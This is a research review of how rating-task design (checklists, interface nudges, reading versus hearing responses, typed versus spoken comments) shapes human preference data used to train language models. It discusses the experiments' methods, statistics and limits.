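Many rating forms ask about specific faults before asking for an overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of this with 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models produced most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. One group of raters checked each text for ten kinds of error and then scored it from 1 to 5, while a separate group gave only the overall score. For almost every kind of error, the link between errors and overall scores was stronger in the first group. The researchers conclude that the checklist primed raters to give more weight to the listed faults.

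The comparison has a weakness, because the error marks all came from the first group. A rater who believes a text contains a false claim will score it lower than one who never noticed the claim, so some of the stronger link would appear even if the checklist did not influence how raters judged quality.

The average scores don't have this problem, and they changed only slightly. Without the checklist, Falcon 40B came first with 3.79, just ahead of MPT 30B with 3.76. With it, MPT scored 3.77 and Falcon 3.66. Falcon's texts had more relevance and formatting errors, so a checklist that drew attention to those errors could explain its lower score. But Command 6B also made many errors, and its score rose slightly, from 3.49 to 3.52. A checklist may therefore change which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but this experiment gives no reason to expect most scores to change much.

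### Bringing raters into line with the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the interface to make people's choices fit the assumptions about human choice built into a training algorithm. Their raters compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid, rather than text, after learning how many points each event was worth. Moving used fuel, coins earned a little, and reaching the destination earned 50 points.

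A rater could judge a path by the points the van earned along it, which the researchers call partial return, or by how far it fell short of the best possible driving, which they call regret. Suppose one van picks up two coins while driving away from its destination, and another drives straight toward the destination but doesn't arrive. The second van has driven better, although the first has earned more points so far. Many algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. If people judge by regret instead, these algorithms may misinterpret a preference for the second van.

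The researchers tried three ways of changing raters' choices. In the first experiment, the screen displayed the computed points or regret beside each path, without telling raters to use the figures. In the second, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes" (to encourage partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (to encourage regret). The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

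| Change | Raters per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing computed figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training raters | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the figures and training the raters moved choices towards both rules. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return, perhaps because most choices in the control group already matched regret.

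Follow-up experiments showed that such effects are hard to predict. When raters learned a rule in the van game and then applied it to a new game with a spaceship, matches with partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, but matches with regret stayed at about 73%. Raters who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect fatigue, which fits Krosnick's point about difficulty. In a version of the van game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule. The question had no significant effect on matches with that rule but moved choices towards regret.

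The training and rewording experiments were small, and their statistical tests treated each choice, rather than each person, as a separate data point, so a few raters' habits could have had a large influence on the results. The researchers also removed people who failed a comprehension test or made an obviously bad choice. They removed 33 of 60 people in the rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from each of the control and partial-return groups, but 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining people may have differed between groups despite random assignment.

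Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these changes as correcting a mismatch. They think raters want the van to do well but express this in a way the algorithm misinterprets, and that the interface helps them express it more clearly. In most conditions, algorithms trained on the altered choices learned to drive nearly perfectly more often than those trained on the control group's choices. One exception was the group trained on partial return, where learning went poorly, which the researchers attribute at least partly to a lack of certain kinds of path in the data.

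The interface may instead have made the data reflect the designers' assumption. After the training experiment, raters reported how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for those taught the regret rule and 4.2 for those taught the partial return rule. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of choices, so raters evidently applied a rule they only partly believed in about as faithfully as one they endorsed.

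Correction is a convincing explanation in the van game because the researchers set the points themselves and could check whether the algorithm learned them. A developer can check code in a similar way by running it, but there is no such check for two condolence messages. If raters trained to prefer brevity choose the shorter message, the data show that they followed their training, not that they find brevity kinder. The exact rules also matter less for chatbots, because most language model training compares single responses, for which the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. Raters' willingness to follow a rule they doubt is more likely to carry over to chatbots.

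### Designing the rating task

None of this evidence establishes an ideal batch length. A developer can shuffle the pairs for each rater, which stops fatigue from affecting the same pairs every time but does not reduce it. Showing raters the same few pairs near the start and end of a session would reveal whether they begin to choose longer responses or call more ties. But if their answers change, the developer still won't know whether the raters have become tired or more skilled.

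If training will use only the winner of each pair, asking raters to choose directly is simpler than scoring each response separately and converting the scores into a choice. Converted scores also produced more ties in Bansal's data. But a comparison can't show that both responses are bad, so the developer may want to ask separately whether either is acceptable. If the aim is to record raters' spontaneous preferences, that question should come after the choice, since asking it first may influence them.

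A tie option makes sense where many pairs are close. Without one, raters who see no difference must guess, and they may favour the longer response. However, the option also lets lazy raters avoid difficult decisions. Including some pairs with a clear winner will expose raters who call everything a tie, but not those who work carefully on easy pairs and give up on hard ones.

Developers should state in the instructions any rule they want raters to follow, and record that the resulting data reflect that rule. Raters can also report how often they agreed with it, as in the van experiment. Eckman and colleagues recommend that designers interview a few people before launch about how they understand each question, a practice from survey research. Raters may not read even carefully worded instructions, since survey respondents often skip instructions. A comprehension test can catch raters who skip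 them, but it doesn't show whether those who pass keep applying the instructions, and a strict test may exclude people who resemble the model's eventual users.

Attention checks catch only the most careless raters. In Hosking's first experiment, raters gave a lower score to a response taken from a different prompt more than 97% of the time. Noticing such a mismatch takes only a glance, whereas finding a false claim can require research. In a second, similar experiment, the researchers told some models to sound authoritative. Raters had been told to look facts up, but they marked factual errors in only 2.2% of those responses, while the researchers found errors in 24.6% of the sample they checked.

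A harder check would put a confident factual error in one response, preferably the longer one, so that a rater who relies on length fails. But raters who notice several planted errors may start looking for mistakes and give less thought to clarity or kindness. Neither comparing raters with one another nor repeating pairs would reveal a shared shortcut, since raters who always pick the longer response agree with each other and with their own earlier answers.

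## Reading responses or hearing them

Readers can see at a glance which of two responses is longer, skip a paragraph, go back to check a date, or ignore a stray bit of formatting. Listeners get every word in order, at the speed of the voice, and have to hear both responses to find out which is longer. They can replay a clip, but finding one sentence in a minute of speech is harder than finding it on a page.

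One would therefore expect listeners to rely less on length, lose patience with digressions, and miss faults that show only when you compare passages. Most of the evidence on hearing and reading comes from surveys, whose respondents usually heard the questions from a person.

### Hearing a question in a survey

*More positive or more extreme?* (2011) combined 18 experiments that compared telephone interviews with another medium. Telephone respondents were more likely to choose the most positive answer on a scale, but no more likely to choose the most negative one. Pew's telephone respondents, who often called themselves "very satisfied" with family life, fit this pattern. The analysis links it to an interviewer's presence, because people dislike giving bad news directly to another person. If that is right, most of the effect should disappear when raters hear responses through headphones and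 answer on a screen.

*Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026), a review of 90 experiments, found that changing the medium usually moved answers by less than 0.2 of a standard deviation. Larger effects were more common when people saw the question in one medium and heard it in the other, or when an interviewer was more involved in one of them. A shift of 0.2 is small for most purposes, but a shift of that size in raters' underlying judgments would turn a 50–50 split between two responses into about 58–42.

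*The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* reports that readers tend to favour early options and listeners late ones only when the list is unordered. On ordered scales, such as those running from "very good" to "very bad", people favour the early options in every medium. Two model responses are a short unordered list, so in preference data, readers might favour the first response and listeners the second.

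### The same words on screen and aloud

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether reading or hearing responses changes how people judge them. They took 100 exchanges, each with two model responses, from PRISM, the dataset that contains the question about South Africa's president. In a quarter of the pairs, one response was at least 449 characters (roughly 75 words) longer than the other. The researchers used a speech program called Kokoro to read all 200 responses aloud in one neutral voice, and replaced any clips with audible faults.

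The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read the responses and half to hear them. Everyone read the earlier part of the conversation on screen, then received the two responses one after the other. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once and could then replay it. Raters scored each response with a slider from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect") that hid the number, and then picked the better response or called a tie. The researchers removed 12 people who preferred a nonsensical response in an attention check, leaving 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged up to 20 pairs, which gave every response eight to ten scores in each medium.

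Both groups used the same slider and submitted their answers to the same bare form, so neither the audience nor the response medium could cause any difference between them. But speech fixes the pace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing a response from the effect of being unable to hurry through it.

| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two scores when the rater chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
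| Median gap when the rater chose a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Average gap when the rater called a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Extra points for each standard deviation of length | 4.92 | 3.52 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

When listeners chose a winner, they scored the two responses much closer together than readers did. Broukhim and colleagues describe this as a narrower decision threshold, meaning that listeners commit to a winner on a smaller difference. If that fully explained the closer scores, listeners should also have called fewer ties, but on the 30 prompts with reported tie rates, the rates were similar, at 36% for readers and 34% for listeners. It seems at least as likely that listeners decided about as readily as readers but placed the two responses closer together on the slider.

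A rule that turns scores into choices will affect the two media differently. If a developer counted any gap under 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' declared preferences would become ties, because their median gap was 20, while most of the readers' would remain.

Longer responses scored higher in both media, but the slope was steeper among readers. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from the medium or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 3.02 points. Listening seems to reduce the effect of length on scores without removing it. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners' judgments could help correct length bias in reward models trained on text, but they call the idea speculative.

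The second response scored about 2.6 points higher than the first, and this recency effect did not differ detectably between readers and listeners. Based on the survey evidence, we would expect readers to favor the first response, but these readers never saw both responses at once. Presenting the responses in sequence probably matters more here than sound does. The effect is small compared with the usual gap between a winner and a loser, so it will mostly change the result of close pairs. Listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials.

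Listeners also gave higher scores overall. They averaged about 7 points more than the original PRISM users, who had rated responses to their own questions, while readers averaged almost the same as those users. This resembles the tendency of telephone respondents to answer more positively, but no interviewer was present here. Raising the scores of both responses equally doesn't change which one wins, but a developer who pooled scores from listeners and readers would overrate the spoken responses.

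Both groups worked faster as the session went on, while their average scores stayed level. The researchers interpret this as practice rather than declining effort, and conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable. Level averages are weak evidence for that, because a tired rater who moves the slider carelessly may score too high as often as too low.

### What readers and listeners noticed

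Raters left 658 explanations of their choices in an optional text box. Listeners used "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail", "response" and "give" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners ask whether a response serves the person, while readers examine its content. Word counts can't establish this, but the three prompts with the largest differences between the media give some idea of what might be happening.

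A user asked for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts with some elaboration, and the other gave a single fact. Readers preferred the three facts, 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact, 91 to 58. A reader praised the longer response for giving facts "as requested", while a listener complained that the user had asked for only one.

Another user wanted a six-month story for professional wrestlers. One response told a livelier story than the other, but it crowned its champion after three months and broke off partway. Readers scored it 45 against the other's 73, while listeners preferred it, 90 to 73, although one of them noticed "glitch sounds" at the end. Half the months were missing, which is much easier to notice on a page than in 72 seconds of narration.

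The third user wanted something light to watch. One response made a reasonable suggestion but then invented a continuation of the conversation. Readers still rated it slightly higher than the other response, 68 points to 66. Listeners, who could not skip the extra text, rated it much lower, 34 to 75.

These cases are the most extreme of 100, and each is based on about nine people per medium, so part of each difference is probably luck. They still fit what one would expect from how people read and listen. They also suggest that neither medium is simply more accurate, because the listeners missed a structural failure that would matter to a wrestling promoter, and the readers forgave a fault that would irritate voice assistant users.

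The kind of request, such as asking for a fact or for advice, did not reliably predict how much the medium mattered.

### Other voices and a spoken conversation

A flat synthetic voice might make any two responses sound alike, which could explain why listeners' scores were so close together. Broukhim and colleagues tested this by having 48 new raters hear 30 of the prompts in three other voices. With two of the voices, when raters declared a preference, the gap between their scores for the two responses was still 12 to 13 points smaller than the readers' gap. The third voice, whose pitch varied nearly twice as much as the original's, produced an average gap of 35 points, compared with 28 for the original voice and 39 for text. This suggests that a livelier voice may widen the gap, but the difference between the third voice and the original could be due to chance, and the two also differed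 in speed and speaker.

In another test, raters heard the earlier conversation as well as the responses. The average gap was about 15 points when one voice read both the user's and the model's turns, and 28 when each had its own voice, not far below the 33 for text on the same prompts. However, 10 of the 22 people in the one-voice group gave nearly the same score to everything, compared with 2 of 23 in the two-voice group. Excluding the faster half of the one-voice group raised its gap to 19.6, close to the 19.0 of the ordinary listening condition. The researchers can't tell whether the single voice bored people or the group happened to be inattentive.

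Raters who heard the whole conversation scored longer responses little or no higher than shorter ones. This would make sense for people who have already listened for a couple of minutes. But the groups were small, and raters who give every response a similar score will show no length effect, whatever they think about length.

Four voices are a small sample. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, played people the same customer-service reply in two synthetic voices and asked which agent they would rather talk to. The voices came from six commercial speech systems, with eight voices each. Voices within one system differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did, so researchers who use one voice per system can easily take a preference for the voice to be a preference for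 the system.

When one voice reads both responses, as in the experiment with PRISM, its general appeal should mostly cancel out, but it may not if the voice suits one response better than the other. Girard and colleagues found that listeners tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, so a slow voice that pauses at every comma will presumably hurt a long answer more than a short one.

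### How many raters a pair needs

Scores vary because some responses are better than others, some raters are more generous, and raters have individual tastes and aren't always consistent. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this variation that comes from the responses. Broukhim and colleagues put it at .312 for a single listener's score and .241 for a single reader's. In both cases, less than a third of the variation in individual scores reflects differences between responses that raters agree on.

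Averaging several raters helps because their quirks partly cancel out. If k people score each response, the reliability of their average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The study averaged 9.2 listeners per response. The top of the fraction is therefore 9.2 × .312, or 2.87, and the bottom is 1 + 8.2 × .312, or 3.56, which gives .81. The same calculation for 8.9 readers with an ICC of .241 gives .74. The difference between the media was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that listeners' scores are about as reliable as readers' scores.

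Researchers commonly call a reliability of .5 moderate and .75 good. By the formula, it would take three listeners or four readers to reach .5, and seven listeners or ten readers to reach .75. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, one judgment of a pair cost about 45 cents for listening and 26 cents for reading. A score with good reliability would therefore cost $3.17 from listeners and $2.63 from readers, so listening would cost about 1.2 times as much as reading. If the two media are in fact equally reliable, it would cost about 1.7 times as much.

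A developer should check these numbers on their own responses before using them. On the 30 prompts the researchers used to test spoken conversations, the ICC for a single score was only .173 for listeners and .085 for readers. Reaching .75 on those prompts would take 15 listeners or 33 readers. Even when raters are just as careful, the ICC falls if the responses are similar in quality, because less of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses.

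Some pairs need fewer raters than others, and an AI model can help find them. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same responses, and people agreed with one another more when its scores for the two responses were far apart. Two other model families gave similar results. The researchers suggest using two raters when the AI scores differ by more than 9 points for speech or 23 for text, and three raters otherwise. This would save a third of the cost on the easier pairs. It would also assign the fewest people to the pairs where the AI is most confident, including any it gets wrong.

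### Agreement on 53 prompts out of 100

Broukhim and colleagues found that the panel of readers and the panel of listeners gave the higher average score to the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. They describe this agreement as near chance, which would produce about 50. But two panels of nine readers would also disagree on some prompts, so we would need to know how often panels using the same medium agree before concluding that people who hear responses have different preferences from people who read them.

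One way to estimate this is to assume that the medium makes no difference and work out how much disagreement the noise alone would cause. What matters is the difference between the two responses' average scores, since its sign decides the winner. Suppose these differences were as reliable as the averages themselves, .81 for listeners and .74 for readers. The differences in the two panels would then have a correlation of √(.81 × .74), or .77. If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, the probability that both panels pick the same winner is

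1/2 + arcsin(.77)/π = .78

The panels should therefore agree on about 78 prompts. With 100 prompts, chance moves that count by roughly 10 in either direction, so agreement on only 53 would be strong evidence that the medium changes preferences.

The assumption behind the 78 is probably too generous. Averages can be reliable because raters agree that some prompts drew two good responses and others drew two poor ones. That agreement doesn't help anyone choose between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one score from the other removes the agreement but leaves the noise in both scores. The exception is noise from each rater's tendency to score high or low, which subtraction does remove, so differences may be at least as reliable as averages in some datasets.

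Individual choices on most of the pairs in this study appear to have been very noisy. Broukhim and colleagues report that a single rater's favoured response matched the winner of that rater's own panel on 60% of prompts for speech and 61% for text. Someone who moved the slider at random would match a panel of nine about 61% of the time, because their own scores count towards the panel's average. Raters who gave both responses the same score may have lowered the reported figures, and matches were far more common on prompts where the AI judged one response clearly better.

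The study's appendix also compares panels within the same medium, using the 30 prompts from the test of spoken conversations. The researchers split each medium's panels in half, and the halves picked the same winner on only 54% to 56% of prompts. A half panel has four or five people, so its results are noisier than a full panel's. By the two formulas above, full panels in the same medium should agree on about 57% to 60% of these prompts, which is within sampling error of 53%.

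That baseline rests on only 30 prompts, and raters' scores were less reliable on them than on the full set, so two panels of readers might agree more often on all 100. The true baseline could lie anywhere from the high fifties to the seventies. The medium may not have changed any winners if the baseline is at the lower end of that range, but it changed many if the baseline is at the upper end. Agreement between the media rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner, but noise alone would produce the same pattern, so the rise doesn't settle whether the medium changed winners. A second panel of readers for the same 100 prompts would have answered that question directly.

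A different analysis of the same ratings gives better evidence than the 53% that the medium matters, because it accounts for the noise in individual ratings. For every trial, the researchers subtracted one response's score from the other's, then fitted a statistical model to these differences that allowed for variation between prompts and between raters. On average, the medium did not shift the differences towards either response. But the model fitted significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt (p < .001). The estimated effects had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so on roughly a third of prompts, hearing the responses instead of reading them would shift the difference by more than 13 points in one direction or the other.

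The reversals also seem to have been more common when a prompt depended on earlier conversation. On the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, the two panels picked different winners 68% of the time, compared with 35% on prompts that stood alone. Noise alone can't raise disagreement much above 50%, so some of these reversals may be real. Listeners had read the earlier conversation but heard the reply, and the switch may have made the connection harder to follow. However, the researchers raise this comparison only when discussing their results, and with just 40 prompts, the difference could be due to chance.

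These results come from speech generated from text that language models had written for a screen. Many developers make their audio data this way, but responses written to be heard might be easier to judge by ear. The readers didn't see the two responses side by side, as raters normally do. That layout makes differences in length obvious at once, so ordinary text ratings might show a stronger preference for longer responses than this experiment found. The researchers also left out offensive and distressing material, which excluded many of the cases where a human-sounding voice might make people more guarded.

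### Training a model on judgments made by ear

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) asked what listeners dislike about responses written for the screen. They had GPT-4 answer 80 requests that someone might plausibly make to a voice assistant, then converted the answers to speech. Three people rated each answer in each medium from 0 to 2 on six criteria. The raters completed both text and audio tasks, in random order.

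| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. When raters marked an answer down for its length or its amount of information, they nearly always complained that there was too much. The first three scores are so close to the maximum that a difference could hardly have shown up, so the table doesn't show that listeners detect errors as well as readers do. Because the same people worked in both media, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

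These listeners disliked long answers, whereas the listeners who heard PRISM responses scored longer ones slightly higher. The two results are compatible because Cho and colleagues asked whether an answer's length was suitable, while the later study asked how good the response was overall. A listener may think an answer drags but still prefer it to one that leaves something out. The answers in the two studies may also have differed in length.

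Users of working voice assistants make similar complaints. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings from ten-minute spoken conversations with seven models, and participants complained of long-winded answers and robotic speech. Nobody in the study used a text version, so the complaints don't show how much of the annoyance came from hearing the answers.

Cho and colleagues then built SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 pairs that people judged entirely by ear. They generated the responses using three language models with different instructions and settings, so that some would suit speech better than others. Raters heard the request and both responses in random order. Once both had finished, they could choose the better one and say how much better it was. To qualify, each rater had to agree reasonably well with the researchers on ten trial pairs. Some raters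 found the task too vague, so the researchers also gave them a list of qualities to consider. SpeechPref therefore reflects the researchers' ideas about good speech as well as the listeners' own.

The researchers used these data to train two small models, OLMo and Falcon, mainly by direct preference optimization. For comparison, they gave the models without this training an instruction based on advice from radio journalism, together with a few examples of answers that work well aloud. The table gives the average number of words in the models' answers.

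| | OLMo | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 211 | 45 |
| With instruction and examples only | 109 | 48 |
| With training only | 175 | 41 |
| With both | 96 | 51 |

New listeners judged 60 pairs of answers for each comparison. They preferred every adapted version to the original model. The versions that combined training with examples did best overall, winning or tying about three-quarters of comparisons on average.

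The training changed more than the length of answers. Falcon's answers were already brief, and its best version wrote slightly longer ones in simpler language. It could still be too terse. When a user asked which nation had once colonised Goa, it answered only "Portugal", and a listener preferred GPT-4's fuller reply. For OLMo, the instruction and examples shortened answers much more than training alone did, so a developer who mainly wants brevity may not need a new dataset.

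The experiment lacks an important comparison with a model trained on the same 20,000 pairs, but judged by raters who read them instead of hearing them. Some pairs set a compact, conversational answer against a long one full of bullet points, and readers might well have chosen the compact one too. The listeners' verdicts show that training on SpeechPref helped, but not how much of the improvement came from having raters listen to the responses.

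### Deciding when to collect by ear

A developer whose users will hear the responses has good reason to let raters hear them too, preferably in the product's voice. If users will read the responses, none of this evidence justifies the extra time. If users will do both, the developer could collect some pairs in each medium and record the medium used for each. It would make sense to start with pairs where the medium seems most likely to matter, such as those where one response is much longer, contains a list, or depends on the previous turn. Having a second panel read the same pairs would supply the missing baseline for the 53% figure.

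Some judgments are better made by reading, even when the product responds aloud. A listener following a story that should cover six months may not notice that three are missing. The developer could have one group read the responses to check facts and completeness and another group listen and choose between them, then decide openly how much each group's judgments should count.

The easiest way to handle ties is to give raters a tie button. If raters gave only scores, the developer needs a cut-off for each medium, below which a gap between two scores counts as a tie. The developer can find it by having some raters both score the responses and declare their ties. A different voice may need a new cut-off, since the liveliest voice in the experiment produced gaps almost as wide as text did. Broukhim and colleagues also recommend keeping the original scores, because applying a cut-off loses information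 about how strongly people felt.

Because listeners tend to favor the response they hear last, developers should play each response first to half of the raters and record the order. With many recorded choices, a developer can estimate the average advantage of coming second. Girard and colleagues did something similar by playing every comparison in both orders, to different listeners, and adding a term for order to a Bradley-Terry model. Broukhim and colleagues prefer scores to simple choices partly because they think nobody can correct a choice for order afterwards, which is true only of one choice by one person. With three raters per pair, one response will be played second to two of them, so the developer should alternate which response gets that advantage from pair to pair.

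## Clicking, typing or speaking the feedback

Raters can give feedback in a different medium from the one in which they receive a response. The listeners in Broukhim's experiment answered with a slider and a button, and raters who read responses on a screen could just as easily talk about them. The presentation medium affects what raters notice, and how they answer then affects how much of their judgment reaches the developer.

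A click records only which response the rater preferred. Suppose a rater compares two answers about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets and clicks the first. If the rater adds, "It warns about kidney damage, but only in the last paragraph", the developer learns what the answer got right and how to improve it. A language model could use the comment to revise the answer. With enough comments, the developer could train a critic, a model that points out faults in other responses. Comments also help check the clicks, since a rater who chose the first answer but praised the second may have pressed the wrong button.

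Much of the evidence on typing and speaking comes from surveys with open questions, which people answer in their own words.

### Who agrees to speak

Speaking should be easier than typing on a phone. *We Need to Talk* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza, 2024) cites an experiment in which people entered short English messages three times as fast by voice as by typing. But many survey respondents refuse to speak their answers.

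*Innovating the collection of open-ended answers* (Gavras, Höhne and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned German smartphone users to type or record answers to six political questions. Although everyone had agreed to answer either way, 45% of those asked to speak left the survey early, compared with 13% of those asked to type. Many of those who stayed skipped questions. As a result, a typical question drew a usable answer from about 40% of the people assigned to speak and 85% of those assigned to type.

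Other studies had similar losses. Höhne, Gavras and Claassen (2024), in *Typing or Speaking?*, asked 1,001 smartphone users sensitive questions. Galasso and his co-authors ran three surveys in Italy, on artificial intelligence, public policy and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and 4,749 people began them. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, asked 1,145 people in Spain about nursing homes. Some had to type their answers. Others were first asked to record or dictate them (dictation turns speech into text on the screen), and could type instead if they skipped the question.

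| Study | What the figures count | Asked to speak | Asked to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavras and colleagues | Left the survey | 45% | 13% |
| Höhne and colleagues | Left the survey | 51% | 24% |
| Galasso and colleagues | Did not finish | 35% | 2% |
| Revilla and Couper, recording | Did not answer the first question | 34% | 4% |
| Revilla and Couper, dictation | Did not answer the first question | 24% | 4% |

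Revilla and Couper placed each person in whichever group had the fewest completed questionnaires, while the other studies assigned people at random.

Letting people choose how to answer reduces nonresponse but produces little speech. In Revilla and Couper's survey, a fourth group could record, dictate or type. Of this group, 84% answered the first question, but only 22% of those answers involved speech. That is about 18 spoken answers per 100 people who saw the question, compared with 40 in the recording group and 61 in the dictation group. The dictation figure is probably too high because it counts everyone who pressed the dictation button, some of whom may then have typed.

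Wuttke and colleagues found the same pattern in their AI interviews on migration. Most participants who could choose picked chat, and dropout was concentrated among those assigned to voice. The final sample contained 571 of the original 1,039 people, partly because the researchers couldn't link about a quarter of the interviews to survey records.

In *Who Is Willing to Use Audio and Voice Inputs in Smartphone Surveys*, Lenzner and Höhne (2022) asked 2,146 members of a German online panel whether they would answer by voice, and about 40% were willing. Those unwilling mostly said they preferred to communicate in writing. Hired raters who know from the start that the job involves talking may refuse less often.

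Refusals on this scale weaken the comparison between typed and spoken answers, even where researchers assigned people at random. The people who finished each version of Gavras's survey were similar in age, sex and education, but nobody measured how talkative they were. If quiet people leave when asked to speak, the spoken answers will be longer on average, even if speaking doesn't change what anyone says.

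### What the extra words contain

In all these studies, people used more words when they spoke than when they typed. Gavras's respondents averaged 39 words when saying what they thought of the Green party and 23 when writing it. In the Italian surveys, spoken answers were about 14 words longer than typed ones, and the average across both groups was 17 words. In Wuttke's interviews, the median was 556 words for people who spoke and 222 for people who typed, although these figures combine people assigned to a medium with people who chose it.

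Extra words are useful to a developer only if they add information. Gavras and colleagues used software that groups related words into topics, and found more topics in spoken answers than in typed ones on five of the six questions. Höhne and colleagues also found more topics in speech. Revilla and Couper used human coders, who found that people asked to record their answers mentioned slightly more themes on the second question, with weaker evidence for the first question. About 13% of the recording group's answers to the first question contained repetition. Fewer than 20% of people in any group answered both parts of either question, and asking them to speak did not reliably increase that share.

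Galasso and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each answer from 1 to 10 for how informative it was. Spoken answers scored 0.67 points higher, and the overall average was 3.4. The researchers told the model to ignore length, but *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) cites evidence that language models used as judges prefer longer responses regardless of quality. The scoring also rewarded reasons and examples, which are hard to fit into ten words.

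A question about when people should be allowed to retire gives more convincing evidence, because human coders as well as AI checked the content of the answers. People who typed were more likely to propose one rule for everybody, while those who spoke were more likely to link the age to a worker's occupation or circumstances. An American experiment, *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions*, also found spoken answers slightly more informative, judged by entropy, a statistical measure of how unpredictable a text is.

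The benefit of speaking may depend on whether people dictate or record their answers. *Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey* reports that iPhone users who dictated gave fewer valid answers and less information than those who typed, while Android users who recorded gave longer, more elaborate answers than those who typed. But according to Revilla and Couper, 63% of the Android users asked to record answered none of the six questions, so the longer, more elaborate answers came from the minority who were willing to record.

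### Is speech more intuitive?

Researchers often describe speech as intuitive and typing as deliberate. Gavras and colleagues drew this conclusion from the length, vocabulary, sentiment and topics of people's answers, none of which directly measures deliberation. They reason that people can revise a typed answer as they go but must give a spoken one in a single attempt.

Gavras and colleagues correctly predicted that typed answers would be shorter, but a small keyboard could cause that without any difference in thinking. They also expected typed answers to be less extreme, because people would tone them down. Spoken answers were significantly more extreme on three questions, but typed answers were more extreme on the question about the AfD, a far-right party, and the other two showed no clear difference. They suggested testing sensitive topics, where people have more reason to moderate what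 they say. Höhne and colleagues did so and found no difference in sentiment or extremity.

The evidence on vocabulary is harder to interpret. One common measure divides the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words. This ratio was lower for speech in both the German and Italian studies. Gavras and colleagues interpreted this as a more varied vocabulary in speech, while Galasso and colleagues interpreted it as a less varied one, which is the standard reading. Longer answers tend to repeat more words, however, so the lower ratio may only reflect the greater length of the spoken answers. The two studies also differ on which medium has the richer vocabulary according to a second measure, Yule's K.

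Wuttke and colleagues describe typed answers as denser, with sentences averaging 29 words against 18 in speech. The medians are much closer, at 19 and 17, so a few very long sentences account for most of the gap. Some of these may be chat messages without full stops. Typed answers were also harder to read according to a standard formula, but that formula depends on sentence length. Gavras and colleagues found speech harder to read on five of six questions and warned that missing punctuation could distort such scores.

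The Italian surveys offer some evidence that speech is more personal. Italian speakers can usually omit "io", the word for "I", and include it for emphasis. If about four in ten of the answers were spoken, the reported averages imply that "io" appeared in roughly 6% of spoken answers and 1% of typed ones. Spoken answers were only about twice as long, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. But the difference in length could explain why first-person verbs appeared in about 35% of spoken answers and 22% of typed ones. A personal answer can also be carefully considered. Many of Gavras's speakers described how they were arriving at their opinion, which sounds at least as much like deliberation as intuition.

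An experiment could test the explanation by disabling the delete key for half the people who type. If their answers then resembled speech, the difference between typed and spoken feedback would probably come from the ability to edit.

A developer may care more about whether an answer reflects what people think than about how they reached it. Survey researchers test this by comparing answers with something else that a valid answer should predict, called a criterion. Lenzner and Höhne describe an earlier study in which Gavras and Höhne scored the sentiment of typed and spoken comments on German political parties and found somewhat higher criterion validity for speech. Gavras and colleagues add that such scores can predict how people vote. The evidence for speech is modest, since people willing to talk about a party may also have firmer opinions about it.

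A comparable test for preference data would be to hide each rater's click and have someone else guess it from the rater's typed or spoken comment. If guesses from spoken comments were more accurate, that would show that spoken comments convey raters' choices more clearly, but not that the choices were better.

### The cost of a written comment

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) measured how long written feedback takes. They hired experienced raters to judge summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, a rater picked the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, the comment 182.5 and the ideal summary 195.5. A developer could therefore collect about three comparisons in the time one comment takes.

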